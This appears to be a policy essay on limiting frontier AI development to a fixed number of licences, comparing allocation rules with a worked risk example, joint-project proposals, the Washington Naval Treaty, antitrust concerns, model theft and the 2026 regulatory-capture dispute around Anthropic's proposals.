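Governments already ration taxi licences, radio frequencies and landing slots at busy airports, and an AI licence would raise many of the same problems.

An applicant would first have to show that it could protect its weights, test its models and give inspectors access. Its home state would have to belong to the treaty, and no owner could hold two licences. Governments could easily set the standard too high. The third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND requires a company to be likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met that level, so requiring it then would have excluded every applicant.

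If more applicants qualify than there are licenses, governments have to choose among them. Giving the licenses to incumbents would suit the leaders but end catch-up for everyone else. Even then, a worldwide limit of eight could force out some existing developers, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten firms producing frontier systems in the United States alone.

Auctioning licences would raise money that could pay for inspections or compensate excluded countries. But the highest bidder may be the company that expects to profit most from weak competition, and a company that has just spent billions on a licence has less left for safety. National quotas would let each government choose its own developers, including a military project that could never win an auction on commercial grounds. Quotas might also give licences to careless developers.

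Allotting licenses by safety record would reward careful developers, but newcomers have no record at the compute cap. It could also punish developers that, like OpenAI, have reported their accidents. Governments would need the common audits proposed earlier before they could rely on this rule.

### Eight places and twelve applicants

Suppose twelve applicants from six countries meet the minimum standard, and auditors can estimate each one's yearly chance of a serious incident. Under the safety-record rule, the eight places go to the applicants with the lowest risk. Under the national rule, each country gets at most two places, which go to its safest applicants.

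| Country | Yearly risk of each applicant | Places by safety record | Places by national quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.5%, 4% | 4 | 2 |
| China | 1%, 2%, 3% | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| India | 3% | 0 | 1 |
| Brazil | 4% | 0 | 1 |
| Combined yearly risk | 21.4% if all twelve train | 9.4% | 13.5% |

Both rules cut the risk considerably, and choosing by safety record cuts it more. But that rule gives India and Brazil no licenses, although both meet the standard. If one of them left the treaty and trained a model without inspection, the safety-record rule would lose its advantage once that project's yearly risk exceeded 4.5%. At 10%, the combined risk would be 18.5%, compared with 13.5% under the national rule.

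The national rule denies licenses to two American companies that are safer than the Indian and Brazilian ones, and the US Senate might not ratify a treaty that closed those two down. Negotiators might well keep the eight places chosen by safety record and add two for India and Brazil, making the limit ten. This would raise the risk to 15.6% but satisfy more governments.

### Terms, revocation and newcomers

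Permanent licences would entrench their first holders, while very short ones would discourage holders from investing in security. If each licence lasted four years and the start dates were staggered, two of the eight would come up for renewal every year. If incumbents kept their licences three-quarters of the time, one newcomer would enter every two years on average.

A developer could lose its licence for refusing an audit, publishing weights without permission or failing to protect them. An international body would have to decide, because a government might protect its own leading company. But under the consensus rule in MIRI's draft, the United States or China could block a decision to revoke the licence of one of its own companies.

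Governments could also take back unused licences, but a developer might then train a model it didn't need just to keep its licence. Similarly, airlines generally lose a slot at a busy airport if they use it less than 80% of the time, and some have flown nearly empty planes to keep one.

A former licence holder may still have its model, so turnover increases the number of organisations with weights even if the number of licences is fixed. With one newcomer every two years, 13 organisations would have held ceiling-level weights after ten years. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring holders to keep their weights in monitored data centres from the start, so that a former holder's copy would remain under supervision.

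Newcomers would need a legal way to prepare. They could build a safety record with models below the trigger, or join an existing license holder as a partner. Without a rule on takeovers, a rich company could buy a license holder to get its license, and a state-owned fund could do the same for its government. Any change of control should therefore require a new application.

### Joint projects that limit numbers, and one that doesn't

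Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest limit, a single secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Members would forbid everyone else from training models above a compute threshold, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested level, and cloud providers would enforce the ban. The facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose limits researchers could prove. It would build more capable systems only after finding such designs, and would share the benefits among all members. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global compute cap, so that the consortium can do research without getting into a race.

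The consortium would be the only project allowed to train above the cap of 10^24 FLOP, but the plan sets no limit on how many developers could train just below it. Late entrants could therefore catch up with other companies and states but not with the consortium. This would be sensible if models trained below the cap were harmless, but otherwise the plan would also need to limit the number of licensed developers.

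Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. As a fallback, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. This is close to a licence limit of eight, except that the laboratories would cooperate instead of competing. Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether governments would agree to any of this.

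Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies, and compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared costs but the United States kept control. The partners would train one model as a pilot and then invest more with each generation. Eventually they would absorb the remaining private and national projects, reducing the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

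Belfield would limit the number of developers without banning any. Chip makers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, or only to the partnership, which would resell them once it had moved on to the next generation. Other companies could then train smaller models or build on the shared one. This would limit the number of developers within the alliance, but China's projects would continue outside it. Belfield considers admitting an adversary too risky because of espionage. Like Belfield's chip agreement, this method would be less effective under a fixed ceiling.

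*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing, researchers and data to build frontier models together. It does not propose limiting the number of developers. It estimates that the European Union has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, but that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous, because it includes people who have moved to American companies and may not want to return. If the project succeeded, it would add one developer to the frontier, though several countries might otherwise have tried separately.

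Mid-sized countries would pool resources mainly to share costs, and a compute cap would reduce that need. The Blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, whereas a run at a fixed ceiling of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at the prices assumed earlier. The European Union plans five computing sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each, and any one of them could finish that run in about a month. A limit on licences would give these countries a new reason to cooperate, because several could share one licence. In the example above, a joint project by India and Brazil would need only one of the eight licences.

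### Unequal quotas in the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of each navy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit a navy's total cruiser tonnage. Navies responded by building many cruisers of almost exactly that size, and developers might similarly use nearly all the compute that a cap allows. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on limits to total cruiser tonnage until 1930, in London, and France and Italy declined to join those limits.

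Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had secretly read Japan's instructions, so the American negotiators knew Japan would settle for 60%. Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the inferior ratio. In 1930, an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had agreed to the London limits over the navy's objections.

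In 1934 Japan demanded equality, and the United States and Britain refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five after two years, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The following year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

The unequal naval quotas lasted for more than a decade, and the navies scrapped ships to meet them. They ended partly because Japan resented the ratio, but Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its military was gaining power at home. In material terms, rejecting the quota was probably a mistake, because American shipyards could build far more than Japan's without limits. A state may therefore reject a smaller share even when an open race would leave it further behind.

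Licence quotas will probably become harder to defend as a late entrant grows stronger. If China accepted two places in 2027 and had the world's largest AI industry by 2035, it probably wouldn't want to renew on the same terms. Scheduled reviews might keep it in the treaty. The agreement should also continue for the remaining members if one leaves. Those members might have little time to respond. Japan's rivals had several years while it built its battleship, but a state with 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

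### Incumbents, competition and antitrust law

Limiting the number of licences gives holders a reason to oppose new ones, because scarcity makes their own more valuable. New York limited its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Eric Miller makes a similar argument against Anthropic's proposals. He expects the next breakthroughs to come from small developers, and warns against letting a chief executive build a "protective moat" around his business.

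Fixed-term licenses and places reserved for newcomers would help, provided current license holders had no vote on either. Governments could also state in advance when they would add places, for instance whenever there were enough inspectors to supervise another developer. But governments would often side with license holders from their own countries, and no rule can fully prevent that.

The effect on prices depends on how few developers remain. In a standard economic model, N identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the resulting price is (a + Nc)/(N + 1), where c is the cost of one unit and a is the most any customer would pay. If a is $100 and c is $20, the price is about $26 with twelve firms, $29 with eight, $47 with two and $60 with one. Cutting the field from twelve to eight would therefore raise prices by about 10%, while a single joint project run for profit would more than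 double them. Governments could limit the increase by requiring license holders to let other companies sell their models.

Having fewer developers would also harm research. Belfield accepts that one project could stifle innovation, impose the same approach on everyone and become bureaucratic, and notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending. With eight developers, several approaches could survive. Governments that adopted a compute cap to slow AI down may also accept a slower pace.

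Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) replies that companies should stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

A legal limit would differ from a private agreement between companies because governments would set it. American law already protects some agreements between competitors that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. Licence holders would still meet often to discuss security and incidents, and could use those meetings to agree on prices. Officials should attend the meetings, and the treaty should explicitly allow coordination only on safety, not on business.

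### Theft and seizure

A thief needs only one copy of a ceiling-level model, so reducing the number of holders from twelve to eight removes four places to steal it from. If the holders' models are equally good, none of the remaining eight becomes a much more valuable target. A joint project above the ceiling, however, would have a better model than anyone else in the world, making it an obvious target for every intelligence agency.

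Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate the facility from the internet, divide its researchers into separate groups and threaten leakers with prison. They point out that the United States kept the Manhattan Project secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. Belfield treats the same project as a warning because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The precedent isn't reassuring, because the project was hidden from most of the public but not from the most important rival.

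A government could seize the model even if no outsider ever broke in. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, but a small host would struggle to resist a superpower that wanted the model. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, where an American president could take control of them. Spreading eight licences over six countries would protect better against the coups described earlier, but eight sites would be harder to secure than one.

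### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Proposals like these quickly attract accusations of self-interest, as the dispute over Amodei's November 2026 plan shows. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calling the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a leading company was promoting rules that would protect it from competitors.

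Amodei's plan also calls for risk assessments and audits, but it doesn't limit the number of developers. Sacks objected instead to fixed costs, which he said "big labs can absorb" but companies making many small custom models cannot. If compliance costs $20 million a year, for example, it takes up 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion and 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million.

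Exempting small companies would address much of this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's earlier framework from 2026 covers only developers that train with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company in the example would be exempt. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said in October that some ideas in a bill Anthropic had written could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

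Sacks makes a good point about fixed thresholds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and will get cheaper. Anthropic's framework would review its criteria every year, but officials could forget to raise the threshold or decide that cheaper models had become dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Exempting every small developer would therefore protect competition but reduce safety somewhat.

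Anthropic also argues that its proposals help its challengers. In an online post, Amodei said he would slow the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", which would hurt the leading companies' business. Another post, written on Anthropic's behalf and archived by The Code, compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. That is a reasonable defence of impartial rules, but a company that helps write the rules has to show that they are impartial.

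Sacks's charge would be much more persuasive against a licence limit. Parekh describes two of Amodei's principles together as "something close to a license to train", because a government agency could stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it. A start-up that passed every test could still go ahead under that plan, whereas a limit of eight licences would exclude a ninth company however safe it was, and the eight holders would profit from its absence. To justify such a limit, governments would need evidence that another careful developer adds a serious risk, and they should get it from people the licence holders don't pay.
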